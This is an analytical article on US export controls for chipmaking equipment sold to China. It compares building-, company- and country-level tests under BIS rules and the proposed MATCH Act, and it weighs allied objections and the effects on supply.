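Washington now decides how fast Samsung and SK hynix may expand a fab, while controls on sales to most Chinese customers still depend on which chips a particular building makes. By 2025, a bipartisan group in Congress had concluded that controlling sales by building was too narrow. They wanted to control sales to the companies that own the buildings and, for machines China cannot make itself, sales to the whole country.

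### Why critics wanted a larger unit

The House select committee on China made the case in its October 2025 report *Selling the Forges of the Future*, which covers five leading toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Together they sold about $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. China accounted for nearly 39 per cent of their combined sales.

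Those figures imply that sales were about $23 billion in 2022 and grew by about $15 billion in the first two years of the facility test. The committee did not claim that the companies had broken the law.

The growth doesn't prove that the test failed to work as designed. BIS meant it to leave mature fabs alone, China was building many of them, and some buyers were probably stockpiling. The $38 billion also includes both machines for ordinary car chips and machines that may now be making AI processors. But in its recommendations, the committee effectively objected to the design itself. It wanted the United States and its allies to ban tools for all of China instead of for particular chipmakers, and to restrict the components that Chinese toolmakers buy.

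One argument for controlling a whole company or country is that a fab can convert a building or move a machine years after the sale. There is little public evidence that SMIC has moved machines or wafers between buildings, but these broader controls do not require it. This makes them easier to enforce, but also unfair to a fab that makes only older chips.

The committee made a stronger case about allies. It found that differences among US, Japanese and Dutch rules let foreign toolmakers sell to Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply.

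### From listed companies to their affiliates

BIS had taken a step towards company-wide control on 29 September 2025, shortly before the committee published its report. Until then, an Entity List entry covered only the organisations BIS named. A legally separate subsidiary could keep buying unless BIS listed it too, although its parent's listing was a warning sign.

Under the new affiliates rule, the parent's restrictions also applied to any company in which listed organisations held at least 50 per cent, directly or through other companies. Their holdings were added together, so if one listed company owned 30 per cent of a new fab company and another owned 25 per cent, the fab company was restricted even though neither owner had a majority.

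Suppose SMIC puts a 28 nm fab into a new company with an unfamiliar name and keeps 51 per cent. Without the affiliates rule, a US supplier could treat the company as unlisted and check only what the fab makes. Under the rule, the supplier would need a licence whatever the fab makes. It would also need one if it knew the company had a listed owner but couldn't establish how large the owner's share was, much as a seller of listed tools does when it can't establish a fab's node.

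The rule worked better for groups with clear shareholdings than for the network that SemiAnalysis attributed to Huawei. A company can direct a fab through contracts, loans or shared engineers while owning little of it. It can also cut its stake to 49 per cent, in which case the supplier would have a warning sign but face no automatic restriction.

The rule was in force for only six weeks. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce on 30 October 2025, BIS suspended the rule from 10 November, and China suspended its newest controls on rare-earth exports. BIS set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026, with the rule returning the next day unless the agency acted again. A supplier dealing with an unlisted affiliate therefore has to check the current regulations to see whether the rule is in force.

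The episode gave supporters of tighter controls a reason to prefer a statute. BIS can suspend its own rule as part of a trade deal, but it can't suspend an act of Congress unless the act allows it.

### The MATCH Act as introduced

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, on 2 April 2026 with ten cosponsors, five from each party. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April with support from one other Republican and two Democrats, including Chuck Schumer.

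Both bills combine a countrywide control on certain machines with a much broader control on certain facilities.

The countrywide control would apply to tools that the United States could bring under its export rules and that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in quantity at a comparable standard. These are often called chokepoint tools. Officials would draw up the list, but both bills require it to include all immersion lithography machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. The list must also include some etching and deposition tools, such as those for through-silicon vias. Officials would refuse licences to send these tools anywhere in China, even to a plant making 65 nm chips.

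The Senate bill has the more exact test of what China can make. For a tool not to count as a chokepoint, Chinese output would have to meet 75 per cent of demand from all countries of concern, and an advanced chipmaker based elsewhere would have to consider the Chinese tool at least as good a choice as the market leader's. Etching machines of a given kind would therefore still be chokepoint tools if Chinese companies could meet 80 per cent of demand but fabs bought the Chinese machines only because they had no alternative. Both bills apply their tests as of the date of enactment, so later Chinese progress would not clearly take a machine off the list.

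The facility control would cover almost any item that is, or could be made, subject to the EAR, not just chokepoint tools. This includes foreign goods that have any controlled US content, however little, or that contain a chip presumably made with US technology. Officials would again refuse every licence, which is stricter than BIS's usual presumption of denial.

Servicing would also need a licence, which officials would refuse. The bills define servicing to include remote work, software updates, training, troubleshooting and passing on good maintenance practice. A ban that broad would affect machines already in China, which can normally keep running under new export restrictions.

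The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to adopt controls with the same practical effect as those of the US. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, presents this deadline as the way to close the gap between US controls and those of the Netherlands and Japan. If the allies did not act, US officials would have to extend American jurisdiction to allied companies' tools. Officials could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps toward adopting the controls.

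The House and Senate bills set different conditions for extending US controls. Under the House bill, officials must extend them unless they can certify that every allied supplier country has acted. The Senate bill treats each country separately. Before acting against one, officials must certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine national security. The Senate bill also describes a negotiated agreement, with incentives for allies, as the best and most sustainable path.

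### Which facilities the two bills cover

Both bills keep a version of the facility test. Under the House bill, a site in a country of concern is a "covered facility" if it produces advanced-node chips, though the bill exempts some foreign-owned fabs. The Senate bill instead covers an advanced-node facility if its owner or operator, or that company's ultimate parent, is headquartered in a country of concern.

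Each bill also covers facilities based on who owns them, regardless of the chips they make. Both name Huawei and Hua Hong, and both cover SMIC, CXMT and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) by referring to section 5949 of the defence act for fiscal 2023, which restricts federal purchases of those companies' chips. They also include any chipmaking-tool company based in a country of concern.

A 28 nm SMIC fab would therefore be a covered facility even if it had no advanced line or wafer bridge and SMIC had no plans to convert it. Suppliers that knew SMIC owned the fab would no longer need to investigate the building.

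The House version goes further into a site's history, covering any facility that "is or ever has been" under the ownership or control of a named company, or manufacturing at its direction. SMIC could not free a fab from the restrictions by selling it to a new company, and Huawei could not avoid them by directing production at a fab that someone else owned. But this part of the definition does not require the facility to be in China, so read literally, it might cover a TSMC fab in Taiwan that once made chips to Huawei's designs. The sponsors are unlikely to have intended that, and the Senate bill drops both the history and the reference to direction.

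Both bills also cover facilities belonging to a named company's business partners, including companies with which it has a joint venture or a joint research agreement. A European chipmaker that developed one product with Hua Hong could find its own fabs in the definition. (In the House bill, the cross-reference in this clause points to a paragraph defining exports, which suggests hurried drafting.)

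The House bill's opening statement of Congress's views lists 15 companies, including Naura, Piotech and the equipment maker ACM Research. The Senate bill's statement lists only the five chipmakers. Neither statement restricts anything by itself. Because ACM Research has its headquarters in California, its sites would not fall under the definition just because it is a toolmaker.

Both bills would exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China from the countrywide control if the company that owns and runs the fab and its ultimate parent are both headquartered outside the countries of concern. Samsung in Xi'an and TSMC in Nanjing would qualify, and SK hynix's fabs should too. The House bill would not exempt a fab that a foreign company built after enactment. The Senate bill has the same cut-off in its countrywide control but not in its definition of a facility.

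The exemption would also end if the fab passed to a Chinese owner. It would not restore Samsung's or SK hynix's Validated End User status, and BIS could still refuse to license an expansion. It also would not override the part of the facility definition based on business partners, so a foreign chipmaker that has a research agreement with SMIC would have reason to seek legal advice.

### What the committee changed

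On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The committee worked from a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), and adopted one further Baumgartner amendment by voice vote. The table compares the replacement text with the two original bills.

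| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | Committee replacement text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Policy on exports | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered sites | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no clear policy of denial |
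| Chipmakers covered by ownership | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | The same five | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, with a condition |
| Their business partners | Covered | Covered | Not covered as partners |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The committee replaced "covered facility" with "key semiconductor manufacturing facility" but kept the test for advanced-node production and the exemption for existing foreign-owned fabs. The definition still includes Chinese toolmakers but no longer lists Huawei or Hua Hong by name. A Hua Hong fab would count if it made advanced-node chips, but one making only 40 nm chips would not count just because Hua Hong owned it.

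The condition on SMIC, CXMT and YMTC is that US end-user or end-use controls already restricted them on 1 January 2026. This changes little for SMIC, because it has been on the Entity List since 2020. CXMT's position is less clear, because BIS left it off the Entity List in December 2024, but the facility test restricts any building where it makes advanced DRAM. The clause covers a facility "of any entity" that "is restricted", and the wording leaves unclear whether the restriction has to apply to the company or to the building. Depending on the reading, the clause would either cover every CXMT site or leave CXMT no worse off than under the existing facility test.

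The committee also narrowed the list of machines. The minimum no longer names tools for through-silicon vias, cryogenic etching and cobalt deposition, though the remaining control-list entries would cover some of them. The older immersion machines appear to stay. The text includes equipment that meets a lithography entry in category 3B993 but drops one of the entry's technical parameters, apparently the one for how accurately a machine aligns successive layers. Officials would also review components such as deep-ultraviolet light sources, lasers and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place.

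The committee text requires a licence for servicing but does not require officials to refuse it. A later passage requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". This phrase could refer to the presumption of denial in the preceding paragraph, or it could mean only that American and allied companies get equal treatment.

American toolmakers would have welcomed another addition to the committee text, which says that nothing in it directs officials to impose controls that affect allied companies differently in practice than American ones. This provision is in tension with a separate duty to issue US rules within 240 days, whatever the allies do. If a lawsuit delayed the extension of US controls to a Dutch company, an American competitor could argue that its own new restrictions should wait too.

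In June, Baumgartner offered a revised version for the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require officials to consult allies when identifying tools and facilities, and would let officials keep their certifications and reports to Congress confidential. Confidentiality might help allied governments cooperate without a public quarrel. It would also leave suppliers without the public list of restricted fabs they had wanted from BIS since 2022.

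### The defence bill

Sponsors often attach other legislation to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July, lawmakers were moving to add the MATCH Act and two measures on AI chips. Cooper and Burke (2026) wrote in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another.

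Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support on 3 December for a group of chip bills that members of his committee wanted in the final package, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His backing mattered because Ricketts's bill had gone to that committee.

The outcome was still uncertain on the morning of 8 December, when IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) warned of a delay. Later that day, a senior House Republican released the negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes a version of the MATCH Act.

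In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), Chris McGuire says that version is softer than the original but would still require a ban on using US technology in exports of several critical advanced tools that companies can now sell to China. If he is right, it would keep a countrywide control on at least some machines.

When the text came out, the House had not yet voted on the MATCH Act but could do so that week. The Senate would also have to pass it and the president sign it before it became law. Even then, officials would have to write the regulations before most sellers faced a new requirement.

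### One immersion machine, three tests

Suppose SMIC orders an older immersion lithography machine for a building that makes only 28 nm planar logic chips and has no physical connection to an advanced fab. The order must go to a foreign supplier, because no American company makes these machines. ASML dominates the market, and Nikon of Japan is its only real competitor.

Whether ASML needs a licence depends on the test, assuming for now that US law covers the machine. Under the building test, ASML would not need one, because 28 nm planar chips are mature and the owner's other fabs don't matter. A company test would require a licence because the buyer is SMIC, whatever the building makes. A country test would also require one, because the machine is a chokepoint tool bound for China.

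In practice, if ASML ships the machine from the Netherlands, BIS's exemption for partner countries leaves the decision on this order to the Dutch government. The MATCH Act's sponsors most want to close this gap, but a larger unit of control would not close it unless the Netherlands cooperated or Washington extended its jurisdiction.

Whether the tests agree depends on the buyer and the machine. The table shows the result of each test alone, assuming US law covers the goods. "Independent" means the Chinese buyer has no link to a named company.

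| Order | Building test | Company test | Country test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion machine for SMIC's 28 nm fab | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Immersion machine for an independent Chinese 28 nm fab | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Immersion machine for TSMC's existing 16 nm fab in Nanjing | Licence | No licence | Exempt |
| Etching machine that China can match, for SMIC's 28 nm fab | No licence | Licence | No licence |
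| Etching machine that China can match, for an independent Chinese 14 nm fab | Licence | No licence | No licence |

No single test restricts every order that might help China make advanced chips. The country test does not restrict a machine that Chinese companies make equally well, even when it is going to an advanced fab. This is defensible if the fab could buy a Chinese machine instead. The company test does not cover an independent advanced fab until officials find it. The MATCH Act bills therefore keep the building test and add company and country tests.

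The tests also differ in what the seller has to know. A facility test requires knowing what happens inside the building, a company test requires knowing who owns it, and a country test requires knowing only what the machine is and where it is going. The country test is by far the easiest to apply, and SMIC can't get around it by moving the machine across the street. A smuggler could still bring a machine in from abroad, or a buyer could try to obtain one from an exempt foreign-owned fab.

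The drawback of that simplicity is that the independent 28 nm fab in the second row loses access to the machine, even if it makes only washing machine controllers and would accept weekly inspections.

### Allied gaps and American reach

Sponsors of the MATCH Act say incomplete controls hurt American companies without stopping China. Moolenaar promised "a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers" in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*. His committee's finding about unequal rules and the exemption covering the SMIC order above support his case. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) also argues that the United States must get its partners to help keep critical equipment from China.

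The sponsors and their critics disagree more about the threat than about the aim of working with allies. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that the Dutch government told Politico the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported on 18 November that the government objected on grounds of both sovereignty and economic risk.

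The Dutch have a good point about sovereignty. The Netherlands already licenses lithography exports, and its officials can weigh the same intelligence against their own interests. Under the MATCH Act, a Dutch company could obey Dutch law and still break American law because its machine contains a chip made with US equipment. In effect, Congress would make allies adopt the American policy themselves or have Washington impose it.

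The United States could probably make the threat work, at least for a while. ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines use light sources made by Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego. Washington could restrict what ASML does with those parts without claiming authority over the whole machine, and the bills expressly allow this. The committee text also suggests using General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which forbids dealing in or servicing an item known to be connected with a violation. The same text would have the head of BIS write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers to explain the new controls and the penalties.

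This kind of pressure has drawbacks that are hard to measure in advance. It gives foreign toolmakers a reason to redesign their machines without American parts, although replacing a light source or thousands of ordinary chips would take years. It could also make allied officials less willing to share what they know about Chinese fabs.

The timetable is also demanding. Japan added advanced lithography equipment to its controls nine months after BIS introduced the facility rule in October 2022, and that took much negotiation. The original bills allow five months. The committee's 240 days are more realistic but give Chinese fabs longer to stockpile. With the maximum extension, buyers would have about eight months under the original bills and ten under the committee text. Under all three texts, officials can extend the deadline only after describing what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

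### Lost sales, Chinese replacements and older chips

Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales could be at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. For comparison, the five toolmakers in the House committee's report together sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024. The $9 billion is an upper figure from October, before negotiators released the softer December text, so the actual loss could be much smaller. The dispute is mainly about what a loss of that size would achieve.

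Toolmakers argue that sales in China help pay for the research that keeps them ahead, and that Chinese fabs will replace whatever they can't import. The record partly supports them. Local companies won 47 per cent of Chinese foundries' machinery tenders between January and August 2023, according to analysts at the Chinese brokerage Huatai Securities, which shows that fabs will buy Chinese equipment when it is available. Once foreign competitors leave, a domestic toolmaker also gains customers who will help it find and fix faults in its machines.

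The sponsors answer that the countrywide control targets tools China can't match. This is most persuasive for lithography. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, doubted that China could make its own chips without the machines and parts in question, saying it "likely won't be able to for years to come" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). That is too strong as a claim about making chips at all, because SMIC already makes 7 nm and denser chips with machines it has, and the bill would not remove those machines. It is more plausible as a claim about how fast SMIC can expand, since each new advanced line that relies on multiple patterning needs more lithography capacity.

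Chinese companies are trying to fill the gap. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion machine designed for 28 nm chips by Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. A machine in testing is still far from printing thousands of wafers a week with few faults. But the test shows that the 28 nm fab in the example may eventually have another supplier, and a ban on the ASML machine would give the fab a strong reason to accept a worse machine.

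Both sides can therefore be right over different periods. A countrywide ban would probably slow SMIC's expansion for some years while increasing demand for Chinese lithography tools. Its value depends on how long Chinese toolmakers need to catch up and how much the delay matters for AI and military computing. The control on Chinese toolmakers' facilities, which stayed in the committee text, is meant to lengthen that delay by cutting off their supply of parts.

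Beijing publicly objects that the measures threaten global supply chains, as Chow reported in July. The concern is most serious for older chips, which cars, appliances and industrial machinery use in large numbers. Chinese fabs supply many of these chips, and a countrywide ban would slow the growth even of fabs that have nothing to do with AI.

A recent case shows how a shortage might develop. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips whose Chinese parent is on the US Entity List. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, which packages most of its chips, and carmakers soon ran short. The case shows that manufacturers can struggle to replace even very cheap chips at short notice, and that China can retaliate by restricting their export. But because China's export restrictions caused the shortage, the case doesn't show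 that limits on chipmaking tools would have the same effect.

Supporters of the bill draw the opposite lesson, that the world should depend less on Chinese fabs. Moolenaar wants more than to keep advanced chips from China's military. He wants the next decade of growth in chipmaking, and the jobs that come with it, to take place in the United States and allied countries. A countrywide ban on immersion machines can serve that broader goal, while the building test can't, because BIS wrote it to let mature fabs grow. This may be part of the ban's appeal to Congress, and it helps explain why Beijing sees the ban as an attack on ordinary industry.

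A ban on new machines would affect the supply of older chips gradually, since existing lines would keep running. The servicing ban in the original bills could act much faster. An immersion machine needs regular calibration and specialised parts, and SMIC's 28 nm output would fall if its machines began to fail without ASML's help. The committee text would require a licence instead of imposing a ban, so officials could let a mature line keep running, though they would have to confirm that it was mature.
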